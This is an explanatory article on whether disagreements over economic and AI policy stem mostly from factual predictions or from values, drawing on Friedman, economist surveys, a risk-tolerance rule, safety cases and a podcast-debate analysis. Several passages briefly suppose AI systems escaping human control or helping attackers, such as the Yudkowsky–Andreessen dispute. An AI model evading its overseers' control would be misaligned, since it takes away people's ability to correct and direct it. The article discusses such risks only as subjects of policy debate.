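# Are AI safety disputes mostly about facts? The Caplan and Miller claim and how safety cases are argued

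## The claim, and what it would mean for disputes about AI

People can disagree about a public policy because they expect different results or because they value different results. Economists have argued for decades over which explains most of their own disputes. The same question arises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers want governments to license or slow the development of these models, because the models might help someone build a biological weapon or might escape human control. Others think such measures would cost a great deal and prevent little. Better evidence should bring the two camps closer if they want much the same things and differ in their predictions, but it can resolve only part of the dispute if they want different things or will accept different amounts of risk.

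### Friedman's judgement

In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966 printing), the American economist Milton Friedman suggested that differences over economic policy "among disinterested citizens" come mostly from different predictions about what a policy will do. He thought progress in economics could in principle remove these differences, but wrote that over differences in basic values "men can ultimately only fight".

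His main example was the minimum wage. He thought that supporters and opponents share the aim of a "living wage" for all but disagree about the policy's effects. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise the pay of people below it, and of some people above it, without putting enough others out of work to cancel the gain. Opponents predict that the job losses will outweigh the gain and leave more people poor. Friedman thought that arguments over trade unions, tariffs and price controls also came from different predictions rather than different aims. He traced much of the quarrel between socialism and private enterprise to different predictions about economies of scale.

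He limited this judgement to the Western world of his day, especially the United States. He granted that two people can agree on every consequence of a law and still disagree about whether they want it, and that people who agree on the economics of the minimum wage might still dispute its political and social effects. He also pointed out that his judgement was itself a factual claim, which evidence could overturn. It concerns how often disputes are about facts, so a single dispute about values does not refute it.

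The minimum wage debate has not helped Friedman's case. More than seventy years later, McKenzie (2025) was still asking why research had not settled it, in *Was Friedman Wrong about the Minimum Wage?* But a long deadlock is weak evidence that the two sides hold different values, because Friedman expected slow progress anyway. Economists can seldom run a decisive experiment, and he complained that failed hypotheses in economics "are always cropping up again". A better test is to find people who agree on the predictions and see whether they still back opposite policies.

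In 2012 the economists Bryan Caplan and Stephen Miller used American survey data to revive a form of Friedman's view. They found that much the same traits, above all education, correlate with people's beliefs about how the economy works and with their beliefs about what policy should be. This supports a weaker claim than Friedman's, because it links the two sets of beliefs without showing that one produces the other.

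### What counts as a factual disagreement

Friedman took his central distinction, between positive and normative claims, from an earlier economist, John Neville Keynes. A positive claim is about what is, was or will be the case, including what causes what. A normative claim is about what is good or what ought to be done. "This model can explain how to culture a virus" is positive, and so is "AI will do most scientific research by 2035", whether or not it turns out to be true. "No company should release such a model" is normative. Friedman added that every conclusion about policy rests on a prediction of the policy's effects, so a normative conclusion about AI always depends on positive premises.

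A "factual" disagreement can mean, narrowly, one about what is true now or, broadly, one about any positive claim, whether it concerns present facts, forecasts or causes. Friedman's thesis needs the broad sense, since he had predictions in mind. Below, "the reduction" means the thesis that an apparent dispute about values is mostly a factual disagreement in the broad sense.

For AI, the answer depends heavily on which of the two senses is used. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found that opposing podcast guests rarely disagreed about current facts and mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes, at least on extinction and jobs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) takes a position that consists almost entirely of causal claims. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a more capable model affects society only through a long chain of causes,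 and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They conclude that institutions have many chances to intervene. They say the core of their thesis is this causal picture, not any particular forecast. Someone could agree with them about everything current models can do and still reject the thesis.

So the claim that disputes about AI are mostly factual has a fair chance of being true if "factual" is meant broadly, and very little chance if it is meant narrowly. But disputes that are factual in the broad sense may not be settled soon. Anyone can check what a model does today, whereas a forecast for 2040 or a claim about how institutions respond to shocks may stay unresolved until after the decision is made.

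Some economists doubt that the distinction between positive and normative statements holds. *Are So-Called Normative Statements Practically the Same ...?*, a George Mason University working paper based on a survey of economics professors, compares "the reform ought to be favored" with "the reform would yield positive net consequences" and proposes that any normative statement can be restated as a positive one in this way. Such restatements are easy to write, but they still depend on a value judgement, because somebody has to decide whose gains and losses to include and how to trade them off. Two people can therefore agree on every gain and loss and still reach different totals.

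### Six places to disagree

A split between facts and values is too coarse for most real disputes. Robert and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis*, started from Friedman's essay and divided each side of that split into three parts. The table sets their worked example, climate policy, beside possible counterparts in AI.

| Kind of dispute | Question | Climate example | AI counterpart |
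| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive: scope | Which parts of the world does the analysis cover? | One country or the whole globe | One model's misuse, or also the race between developers |
| Positive: model | Which mechanisms explain what happens? | How the climate responds to emissions | Whether more capable models tend to be better behaved |
| Positive: estimate | What values do the model's parameters take? | The cost of cutting emissions | The probability that a model helps an attacker succeed |
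| Values: standing | Who counts? | Foreigners and future generations | Future generations, and perhaps AI systems themselves |
| Values: criteria | What counts? | Fairness, or respect for nature | Whether a loss of human control is bad in itself |
| Values: weights | How much does each count? | Present against future people | Lives that faster research saves against lives that a disaster takes |

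Under this scheme, economists who argue about the minimum wage often agree on scope and the basic model but disagree about estimates, such as how strongly the supply of labour responds to wages. The categories sometimes overlap. The decision to study only one country's costs may follow from a view that foreigners do not count, even though it looks like a technical choice of scope.

Unlike Friedman, Robert and Zeckhauser think that differences in values play a large part in most policy debates. Their main illustration is the fight over American health insurance in 2009 and 2010, when Senate Republicans and Democrats split completely. They reason that different estimates of elasticities would not have divided senators so neatly by party. The split is weaker evidence than it first appears, because party loyalty alone could produce it, and Robert and Zeckhauser acknowledge that politicians sometimes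 oppose each other while agreeing on both facts and values. Friedman's claim is also about disinterested citizens, and senators hardly fit that description.

Their warning about advocates is more useful for the AI case. Because it is hard to talk people out of their values, advocates often present a difference in values as a difference over models or data. A disagreement about values may therefore lie behind an argument made entirely of forecasts, and counting the premises people state in public could make the reduction look truer than it is.

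### A rule for permitting a system

A little arithmetic shows how predictions and values combine. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to permit an AI system. Let B be the benefit of permitting it, p the probability that it causes a disaster, and H the harm if the disaster happens, with B and H in the same units. The expected harm is p × H. A simple rule is to permit the system if

B > pH, or equivalently p < B/H.

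The ratio B/H is the tolerance threshold: the level of risk above which the decision-maker will not proceed.

If B = 1 and H = 100, the threshold is 1%. Someone who puts p at 5% expects a harm of 5 against a benefit of 1, and refuses. Someone who puts p at 0.1% expects a harm of only 0.1, and permits. These two people have identical values but choose opposite policies, as in Friedman's minimum-wage example. Their dispute would end if both estimates fell on the same side of 1%, even if they still disagreed about p.

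Now suppose everyone agrees that p is 2%, and B is still 1. A person who sets H at 100 expects a harm of 2 and refuses, while a person who sets H at 20 expects a harm of 0.4 and permits. They agree on the prediction but choose opposite policies. Their thresholds are 1% and 5%, so the difference in values matters only while the agreed probability lies between those figures. If evidence moved p down to 0.5% or up to 10%, they would choose the same policy without changing their values. Whether a difference in values has any practical effect therefore depends partly on the facts.

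Real opponents probably differ on both p and H. Suppose one official puts p at 4% and H at 100 and refuses to permit a system, while a colleague puts p at 0.1% and H at 20 and permits it. The first official would permit the system after adopting either one of the colleague's figures, since 0.1% of 100 is 0.1 and 4% of 20 is 0.8. The colleague would refuse only after adopting both of the first official's figures, because changing just one leads to the same two results. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger question, so in this example the probability is a crux for the first official but not for the colleague. The question of what a dispute is really about may therefore have no single answer that fits both sides.

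The rule simplifies by using one number, H, for both a prediction of what the disaster would do and a judgement of how bad that would be. B combines the two in the same way. The people who set H at 100 and at 20 disagree about values only if they expect the same disaster and rate it differently, perhaps because one of them counts the loss of future generations. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as as bad as a certain loss of 1. People who give extra weight to irreversible losses reject this, and Robert and Zeckhauser classify their objection as a dispute about values, specifically over weights.

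### Who has applied the reduction to AI

Several writers have applied Friedman's argument to AI, mostly without mentioning him. The most direct is Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, which argues that debates about AI often rest on unstated factual assumptions even when they look like clashes of values, as when the investor Marc Andreessen attacks "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies of progress. Opponents of regulation generally expect AI to matter less than supporters of regulation do. To show the gap, the post cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who estimated a 15% chance that an AI able to build a structure that captures the sun's whole output will exist by 2030, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who guessed that advanced AI will add a quarter to half a percentage point to American growth. People whose forecasts differ that much would disagree about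 policy even if they shared the same values. The post acknowledges that some disputes do come from conflicting values, and that whether AI systems deserve moral consideration may never be resolvable as a question of fact, even in hindsight.

Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, narrows the dispute to how much AI would speed up progress in physical technology. Many people who worry little about extinction now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within a few years. Cotra suspects they also expect it to change the physical world slowly. She asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Some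 people expect centuries' worth within months. Sceptics expect a modest speed-up, or just enough help from AI to keep the old pace going. Cotra uses the answer to derive views on a range of policy questions, including whether a six-month lead would let one country dominate the rest and whether to slow AI down.

The last of those steps doesn't follow from the forecast alone, because faster technology raises both the benefit of going ahead (B in the rule above) and the harm (H). Someone could share Cotra's forecast, expect a century of medical progress in one year, and want to speed up because they care most about people now dying of disease.

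Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe something close to this. They sort the camps by two beliefs: how far AI could transform society, and how much slow-moving institutions will hold its effects back. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics fall into the same group, since both expect superintelligence to overcome institutional obstacles. Yet the company heads are building the technology, while the critics want to slow it down. This does not refute the reduction, because they may well differ over p, the chance that it goes wrong, but it does show that people can agree on how powerful AI will be and still disagree about what to do. Kapoor and colleagues also describe people for whom preserving the status quo has become a goal in itself, which is a value rather than a forecast.

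Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* takes the contrary view that most AI debates "aren't really about evidence". It argues that nobody has seen superintelligence or a fully automated economy, so the evidence leaves the conclusion open and people fill the gap with philosophy, political instinct or tribal loyalty. Yet at least three of its five disagreements are positive in the broad sense. They concern whether capable models will tend to have good values, whether language models can produce new explanations, and whether AI will replace workers. The clearest exception is the choice between precaution and learning by trial and error, which depends on how a person weighs irreversible mistakes. The essay makes a good case that present evidence cannot settle these arguments, but that does not mean they are about values.

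### Safety cases

The difference between a prediction and a threshold has practical consequences for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has three parts. The claim states what is supposed to be true, for instance that releasing a certain model with its present filters adds less than one in ten thousand to the annual chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. The argument gives the reasons the claim follows from the evidence. In this example, the reasons are that an attacker would need help with particular steps, the model offers little uplift on them (it adds little to what the attacker could do with other available tools), and the filters block most of what remains. The evidence is the test results, trials and records of attempted misuse that support those reasons.

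In the rule's notation, the argument and the evidence bear on p. They don't show that one in ten thousand is low enough, because that threshold has to come from B/H, and so partly from what people value. More test results might persuade a reader who doubts the estimate, but they wouldn't change the mind of a reader who accepts it and would tolerate only a tenth of the risk.

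## Surveys in economics: do beliefs or values explain policy views?

Testing Friedman's claim requires data on many people and many issues. The obvious method is to ask each person what they think a policy would do, what they value and whether they support it, then see whether their beliefs about its effects or their values better predict their support. Economists have mostly surveyed other economists this way, which suits Friedman's claim fairly well because academic economists are about as close as anyone comes to his informed and disinterested citizens.

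### Traits that predict both kinds of belief

Caplan and Miller studied the general public using the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy and the General Social Survey, which has tracked the opinions of American adults since 1972. Earlier research had suggested that people's positive and normative beliefs about economics have little to do with each other, but Caplan and Miller found that the same traits predicted both. Education was by far the strongest predictor, and others included being male, having a growing income and having a secure job. People with these traits tended to share the positive beliefs of trained economists, and their normative beliefs shifted in the same direction.

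Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, had already analysed the first of these surveys. Interviewers telephoned 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates and asked both groups the same questions. One set of questions listed possible reasons why the economy was not doing better, and respondents rated each as a major reason (2 points), a minor reason (1) or not a reason (0). Excessive spending on foreign aid averaged 1.52 among the public and 0.15 among economists. Caplan used regressions to estimate how well each trait predicted answers among people with the same other traits. More educated people tended to answer more like economists, but people with high incomes or conservative politics did not.

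Telling positive questions from normative ones is harder than it sounds. Caplan treats the answers to this survey as positive beliefs, yet one question asks whether petrol prices are too high, too low or about right, and another asks whether trade agreements are good or bad for the economy. People's ideas about a fair price probably affect their answers to the first. When a "positive" question contains a judgement like this, some of the overlap between its answers and normative beliefs comes from the wording.

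The larger problem is that shared predictors can't show whether beliefs shape policy views. Education could top both lists because educated people learn how the economy works and change their policy views as a result, as Friedman would expect. But schooling might also pass on the beliefs and the policy views separately, or people might pick up the politics of their educated friends first and the matching beliefs later.

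A belief and a policy view can be only weakly related even if education is the best predictor of both. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if one falls as the other rises). Suppose education has a correlation of 0.3 with the belief that trade creates jobs, and also 0.3 with support for free trade. If nothing else connects the belief and the policy view, the correlation between them is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The belief would then account for less than 1% of the variation in support.

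Education may also be a proxy for intelligence. In *Intelligence makes people think like economists* (2010), Caplan and Miller went back to the General Social Survey and added a measure of intelligence. The estimated effect of education on economic beliefs fell sharply, and education dropped to second place among the predictors.

A normative belief about economics rests on predictions as well as values. If researchers find that education shifts normative beliefs, they have to measure values separately to tell whether it changed people's values or their predictions.

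### Measuring estimates, values and policy views together

For *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed labour economists and public economists (who study taxes and government spending) at the universities with the 40 leading American economics departments. They sent the questionnaires in the summer of 1996, and 65 labour economists (a 39% response rate) and 69 public economists (66%) replied.

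Respondents marked their view of each policy proposal on a line from "strongly oppose" (0) to "strongly favor" (100). They also gave their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs would disappear if the minimum wage rose by 10%. Four more questions were about values. Two were about whether the federal government should do more or less to redistribute income, with the second assuming that redistribution would not distort incentives. The other two were about equity versus efficiency and individual versus social responsibility. Answers to the four were closely correlated, so Fuchs and colleagues combined them into a single left–right score.

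The specialists disagreed about almost every proposal. Only one of the 13, a 25-cent rise in the petrol tax, had at least three-quarters of respondents on one side. On a typical proposal, answers were about as spread out as if people had placed their marks evenly along the whole line.

Economists' values predicted these policy views much better than their economic estimates did. Among labour economists, the median correlation with a policy answer was 0.53 for values answers and 0.18 for economic estimates. Among public economists, it was 0.35 for values answers and 0.13 for estimates. Many of the estimates have no obvious bearing on the policy they were paired with, which would lower the median, so Fuchs and colleagues also looked only at pairs that economic theory connects. The medians for estimates rose only slightly, to 0.19 for labour economists and 0.15 for public economists.

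They then ran three regressions for each proposal, using the values score alone, the relevant estimates alone, and both together:

policy view = b₀ + b₁ × values score + b₂ × estimates + error

The table gives the percentage of the variation in policy views that each version accounts for.

| Proposal | Values alone | Estimates alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Labour economists** | | | |
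| Raise welfare payments to poor families | 47.1 | 3.7 | 51.3 |
| Tax all wages for Social Security, at a lower rate | 5.6 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | 28.4 | 19.7 | 36.3 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 50.7 | 2.5 | 50.7 |
| End federal job training | 34.6 | 12.3 | 40.9 |
| Let workers form a union by signing cards | 35.7 | 10.7 | 40.6 |
| **Public economists** | | | |
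| Raise welfare payments to poor families | 45.5 | 11.5 | 48.8 |
| Raise the petrol tax | 21.0 | 0.5 | 23.2 |
| Tax all wages for Social Security, at a lower rate | 35.7 | 3.1 | 35.8 |
| Replace income and estate taxes with a value added tax | 7.6 | 12.4 | 16.1 |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 18.6 | 17.8 | 31.3 |
| Fund schools more at state level | 11.0 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Replace part of Social Security with savings accounts | 2.2 | 8.8 | 10.1 |

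The minimum wage is Friedman's own example, and the result counts against his claim. Values alone account for about 51% of the variation in economists' support for raising it, and the job-loss estimate alone for 2.5%. Adding the estimate to a regression that already includes values does not visibly improve the fit. The estimates did vary, with the middle half of the economists putting the loss of teenage jobs from a 10% rise between 0% and 3%. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that labour economists may care more about how the minimum wage distributes income than about its effect on employment. They also note that a 1996 survey by Robert Whaples found less support for a rise among labour economists who expected larger job losses, though it did not control for values.

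Among labour economists, an estimate mattered most for views on affirmative action. They estimated the share of the pay gap between men and women caused by employer discrimination, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30%. After allowing for values, an economist whose estimate was 20 percentage points higher scored the proposal to end the programme about 11 points lower. The estimate alone accounts for 19.7% of the variation in scores and values alone for 28.4%. Together they account for only 36.3%, much less than the sum, because left-leaning economists also tended to give higher estimates. The survey provides no way to divide this overlap between the estimate and values.

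In the survey by Fuchs and colleagues, public economists who expected central school funding to raise test scores tended to favour it, and this expectation was a better guide to their position than their values or politics. This is the survey's clearest case of a policy view following a prediction, but it is a strange one because research on the question was thin and contradictory at the time. Some respondents may have started with a view about who should fund schools and guessed the effect on test scores to match.

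The other rows where estimates explain more of the variation than values do are less convincing. The equation for the value added tax includes several estimates, and each extra variable can only raise the percentage explained. The estimates alone did not pass the usual test for ruling out chance on that proposal, on the savings accounts or on the labour economists' view of the Social Security tax. Results from samples of this size are also unstable. On the Social Security tax, which both groups were asked about, values accounted for 35.7% of the variation in one group and 5.6% in the other.

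In the regressions, values and estimates together account on average for 38% of the variation in policy views among labour economists and 27% among public economists. Most of the disagreement is still unexplained, so it would be wrong to attribute most of it to values.

### Agreement on facts among health economists

Two years earlier, Fuchs's *Economics, Values, and Health Care Reform* (1996) reported a survey of about 50 leading health economists. Fuchs scored disagreement from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (people divide evenly among the possible answers). The average was 0.77 on health policy questions and 0.52 on positive questions about what determines health and health spending. Disagreement on the positive questions seemed to play no part in the disagreement over policy.

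Fuchs also put his questions to economic theorists and practising physicians. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, 81% of the health economists, 68% of the physicians and only 37% of the theorists agreed that technological change in medicine was the main reason health care had taken a growing share of the economy. So the health economists largely agreed on a factual question that still divided other economists, but they still disagreed about policy.

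This pattern does not appear everywhere. *UK and US Health Economics* (1998) repeated much of the survey in Britain and found less agreement on positive questions, and more on policy questions, than in the United States. In *Conocimientos, valores y políticas en economía de la salud*, Puig-Junoy, Ortún and Ondategui surveyed health economists, health managers and physicians in Spain and found no significant difference in agreement between the two types of question.

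A later American survey, Morrisey and Cawley's *Health Economists' Views of Health Policy* (2008), looks more like the first. It found that health economists agreed on most issues of fact and disagreed on issues that depend on values. They were most divided on whether the United States should adopt a Canadian-style system of compulsory health insurance, which 47% supported. But that is a policy conclusion, and people could reject it because they expect long waiting lists or slower medical innovation. Calling it a disagreement over values assumes that values rather than factual beliefs explain the split, which is the question at issue.

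### Do experts ignore facts?

The economist Robin Hanson concluded from these surveys that most policy opinions are "apparently determined almost entirely by values", although facts are obviously relevant to them. In *On Policy, Fact Experts Ignore Facts*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he began his health economics course each year with data showing that learning data would not change students' opinions on health policy.

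Hanson's summary, which relied on a 1997 draft, *Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, claims more than the published numbers support. In the 1998 tables, after allowing for values, the estimates still help to predict policy views on six of the 13 proposals at the 10% significance level, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The results for the other seven are only weak evidence that the estimates have no influence. With 65 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to pass the usual 5% test, so a survey this small will often miss a real but modest effect.

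People's policy views can also depend on a factual belief that does not divide them. One commenter on Overcoming Bias gave the example of a bottle labelled "DRINK ME". Nearly everyone thinks that whether a shop should be allowed to sell it depends on whether the liquid is poison. If everyone also agrees that it is poison, the correlation between beliefs and policy views is zero, even though learning that the liquid was safe would change most people's minds. Fuchs's health economists may have been in a similar position on the points where they agreed. The labour and public economists were not, because their estimates varied widely.

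Caplan discussed the matter with Hanson, his colleague at George Mason University, and then replied on Econlib (2007) that Hanson's summary was "at best misleading". He wrote that many studies do find a correlation between beliefs about facts and policy views, and that Hanson's real point was that these beliefs add nothing once the researcher controls for core values. Caplan then argued that facts can affect policy views by changing values, as when studying health economics weakens a student's conviction that nobody should put a price on human life. A regression that holds values constant would hide that change, because it compares only people with similar values.

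Caplan is right about the statistics, but his argument does not work for the minimum wage. If economists' beliefs about job losses had changed their values, and their values had changed their policy views, then their estimates of job losses should predict their policy views well when values are left out of the regression. But those estimates account for only 2.5% of the variation in policy views. The median correlations of 0.18 and 0.13 are also weak, and Fuchs and colleagues calculated them without any controls.

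His argument is stronger on welfare payments. Public economists who thought that men's working hours respond strongly to pay were less keen on higher payments, and this estimate alone accounts for 11.5% of the variation in support. Its apparent effect falls by almost half once the regression includes values. A belief about incentives may have made these economists less favourable to redistribution in general, or economists who already disliked redistribution may have found the high estimates more believable. Hanson thought Caplan's idea "a slim hope" and wanted data on how opinions change over time, which would be needed to decide between these explanations.

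In a small experiment, Fuchs and colleagues had a randomly chosen half of the labour economists answer the questions about estimates before the questions about policy. The order made no significant difference to support for five of the six proposals, but economists who answered the estimate questions first were less likely to support higher welfare payments, even after allowing for their views on redistribution. With six proposals, one such result could easily be due to chance.

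Caplan made a broader argument in Bet On It's *Does It Matter If We're "Reality-Based"?*. He accepted that values explain some political disagreement, but asked whether opponents of immigration would keep opposing it once convinced that it leaves 90% of native-born Americans better off. Surely many would not. But this thought experiment involves a very large change of belief, and real disputes usually involve smaller ones, such as a labour economist moving from expecting a 1% loss of teenage jobs to expecting 2%.

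### Is a question about redistribution already a policy question?

Critics can also object to how Fuchs and colleagues measured values. For their first values question, they asked what the federal government should do about income redistribution, which sounds much like a policy question. An economist might answer "less" because taxes and benefits discourage work, making redistribution expensive. In that case the "values" score partly measures a factual belief, and its close correlation with views on welfare payments is unsurprising because the two questions are nearly the same.

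Fuchs and colleagues were not persuaded by this objection, though they admitted that it is difficult to test. They noted that the values answers correlate strongly with one another (median 0.71) and fairly strongly with the policy answers, while the policy answers correlate only weakly among themselves (0.39 for labour economists and 0.20 for public economists). They took this as evidence that the values answers are more than a summary of people's views on particular policies.

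This reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose the policy answers correlate only because they all reflect one general attitude. If two typical answers correlate at 0.39, each correlates with that attitude at about √0.39 = 0.62. A question that measures the attitude directly should therefore correlate more strongly with policy answers than they do with one another, whether the attitude is a basic value or just an overall opinion of government programmes.

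The questionnaire's second values question is a better test. It repeated the first but told respondents to assume that redistribution would not distort incentives. Support rose by an average of about 12 points among labour economists and 16 among public economists. The critics are therefore partly right, since beliefs about incentives influence what economists say about redistribution.

But if those beliefs were the main source of *disagreement*, the answers should have moved closer together once all the economists made the same assumption. Instead, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose from 23 to 26 points among labour economists and fell only slightly, from 21 to 19, among public economists.

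The remaining disagreement need not be purely about values. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that economists may also disagree about what redistribution does to crime, family stability, political harmony and investment in children. The question removed disagreement about only one prediction, and specifying more assumptions might have narrowed the gap further. Researchers could do the same for AI by asking people which rules they would support if the chance of a disaster were, say, 1%, and comparing how much the answers vary with how much they vary when people use their own estimates.

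### What a single estimate leaves out

Fuchs and colleagues measured values with four questions but often measured beliefs about a policy's effects with only one or two. This biases the comparison towards values.

One possible explanation for the gap between the correlations of 0.19 and 0.53 is random error. Respondents may misread a question or give a hasty guess, and such noise weakens any correlation. Averaging four similar answers cancels much of this noise, but all of it remains in a single estimate. In the standard formula, noise in the estimates multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the share of their variation that is genuine. For noise alone to reduce a true correlation of 0.53 to an observed 0.19, that share would have to be (0.19 / 0.53)², or about 13%, with the other 87% being noise.

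That much noise seems unlikely. Fuchs and colleagues checked one source, different readings of a question about how men's work responds to pay, and found that it explained less than a fifth of the variation in the answers. Other errors would add to this, but probably not enough to reach that level.

The other, more serious reason is that a forecast of teenage job losses is only a small part of what somebody needs to know to judge the minimum wage. It leaves out whether the workers who gain live in poor households, whether prices rise, and whether employers cut hours or training instead of jobs. Two economists could give the same estimate and still expect quite different effects on the poor. In Robert and Zeckhauser's terms, the survey covered disputes over estimates but mostly missed disputes over scope and over the model. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that a richer set of estimates might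 have explained more of the disagreement.

Researchers could easily repeat this mistake in a survey about AI. If they asked only for the probability of a catastrophe, they would miss people's beliefs about whether regulation works, whether other countries would follow, and how much good the technology would do in the meantime. A weak correlation between that probability and support for regulation would then be little evidence of how much factual beliefs matter.

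Better estimates do not always reduce disagreement, even when experts accept them. The economist H. Gregg Lewis spent years reconciling studies of how much unions raise their members' pay. By 1996 half of the labour economists gave figures between 10% and 15%, the narrowest agreement in the survey. Yet they disagreed widely about whether to make it easier to form a union. Fuchs and colleagues had expected the pay estimate to be a poor guide to views on policy, because a large effect on wages means both a bigger distortion of the labour market and a bigger transfer to workers. An economist who cares most about efficiency and one who cares most about equality can use the same number to support opposite policies.

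### "Ought" and "net benefit"

In a comment on Caplan's 2007 post, the economist Daniel Klein wrote that the distinction between values and positive beliefs has much less substance than people suppose. He later tested a version of this idea in the survey behind the proposal that any normative statement can be restated as a positive one. In 2013, Klein, Briggeman and colleagues (2021) mailed questionnaires to 3,000 US economics professors and got 574 back.

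The questionnaire described three reforms, on immigration, marijuana and the approval of medicines. Most respondents said whether each reform "ought to be favored" and whether it would have good results overall for humankind. Four versions worded the second question differently, from "positive net economic consequences" to "be good for". Klein and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly) and subtracted each person's "ought" score from their "net benefit" score. Across all three reforms and all four wordings, the average difference was 0.01.

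That figure is so small partly because two larger differences cancel out. On immigration the average difference was −0.19, meaning economists were more willing to say the reform would do good than to say it ought to happen. On marijuana the pattern reversed, with an average difference of +0.26. Both differences kept the same sign under all four wordings, so they are unlikely to be random. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the differences might not have cancelled out for other reforms, but argue that they should average out over a wide enough range of issues.

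Between 50% and 82% of respondents, depending on the reform and the wording, gave the same answer to both questions. Most economists seem to treat "this would do more good than harm" and "we should do this" as close to the same statement. But the two questions appeared one after the other, so some respondents may have matched their answers to look consistent.

An answer about net benefit already contains a value judgement. If researchers classify it as a positive (factual) belief, positive beliefs will seem to predict policy views extremely well, because respondents have given nearly the same answer twice. Some questions in the 1996 survey that Caplan and Miller used, such as whether trade agreements are good for the economy, come close to asking about net benefit. So does the common poll question of whether AI will do more good than harm. To test whether policy views reduce to positive beliefs,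 researchers have to ask about particular effects, such as how many jobs will disappear or how likely an attack is, and ask about net benefit in a separate question.

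## Analyses of recorded debate: which premises opposing speakers dispute

A survey can only test the beliefs that researchers think to ask about, whereas speakers in a recorded debate choose their own premises. If two speakers reach opposite conclusions about AI, a researcher can find the first premise on which they disagree and see whether it is a prediction or a value.

Koçak and colleagues analyzed the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series whose guests include many of the best-known people on each side of the AI debate. The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* covers 493 episodes. It finds that about 85% of root disagreements on existential risk are factual in the broad sense, which includes forecasts and causes, but only 19% are factual in the narrow sense.

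### From interviews to root disagreements

Language models summarised what each guest said about AI and turned the summaries into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion, the premises behind it and the links between them. One model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic worked separately, and a third compared and merged their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI, which the models marked as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

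Every premise belongs to one of five types.

| Type | Form | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | X is or was the case | Past technological revolutions removed some jobs and created others (Sam Altman, head of OpenAI) |
| Forecast | X will happen | AI will make many jobs go away (Altman) |
| Causal | X causes or prevents Y | Automation produces wealth gaps (Ray Dalio, investor) |
| Definitional | X counts as Y | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science (Marc Andreessen, investor) |
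| Evaluative | X is good or bad | Replacing human company with AI in dating is undesirable (Andrew Huberman, neuroscientist) |

Factual, forecast and causal premises are all positive claims. Definitions don't clearly belong with either facts or values, so the totals below exclude them from the positive share.

People rarely state every premise. If a guest moves from "AI could kill everyone" to "this risk is unacceptable", the models add the missing premise that killing everyone is bad. This step assumes that speakers are trying to be coherent, but not that they are sincere.

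For each topic, the models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, listed where their premises conflicted, and worked out which conflicts depended on others. A conflict that doesn't depend on another is a root disagreement, and a pair of speakers can have several.

Andreessen and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, had four conflicts and two root disagreements: whether arguments for existential risk can be tested at all, and whether the story of an AI escaping its operators contradicts itself. The models classified their dispute over whether an escaped AI could kill everyone as a consequence of the second root disagreement. These comparisons used separate interviews, sometimes hundreds of episodes apart, so the speakers had no chance to answer each other.

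A type of premise might often be a root simply because speakers use it a lot. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the roots with a baseline, its share of all the premises in the two chains. For example, if one guest uses 12 premises and the other 31, and five of the 43 are evaluative, the baseline for evaluative roots in that pair is 5/43, or about 12%. The overall baseline is the average across pairs.

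### Three topics compared

The table shows the percentage of root disagreements of each type, with the baseline in brackets.

| Type | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 40.1 (28.7) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Factual | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Definitional | 4.0 (5.5) | 0.2 (2.5) | 10.4 (4.1) |
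| Evaluative | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 29.6 (25.7) |
| All positive types | 85 (78) | 93 (82) | 60 (70) |

The 85% for existential risk is less striking given that 78% of the guests' premises were positive, so picking premises at random would give nearly the same result. The shift among positive premises is more informative. Guests cite present facts most often, but those facts are the root of a disagreement only half as often as expected from the baseline, while forecasts are a root more than twice as often as expected.

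Evaluative premises make up 11.1% of the roots on existential risk but 16.1% of all conflicts, which is close to their baseline. So opposing guests clash over values about as often as their use of value premises would suggest, but the models classified many of these clashes as following from another disagreement. Those classifications may be premature, because people usually predict an outcome before they evaluate it, so a search for the earliest conflict will tend to find the prediction first. Two guests could agree on how likely an outcome is and still value it differently.

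Of the three debates, the one about employment best fits the view that disputes reduce to facts. Forecasts and causal claims account for about 86% of its roots, and values for less than 7%. Koçak and colleagues consider it the easiest to resolve, since researchers can measure whether AI is displacing workers now and will partly learn over time whether it does so later.

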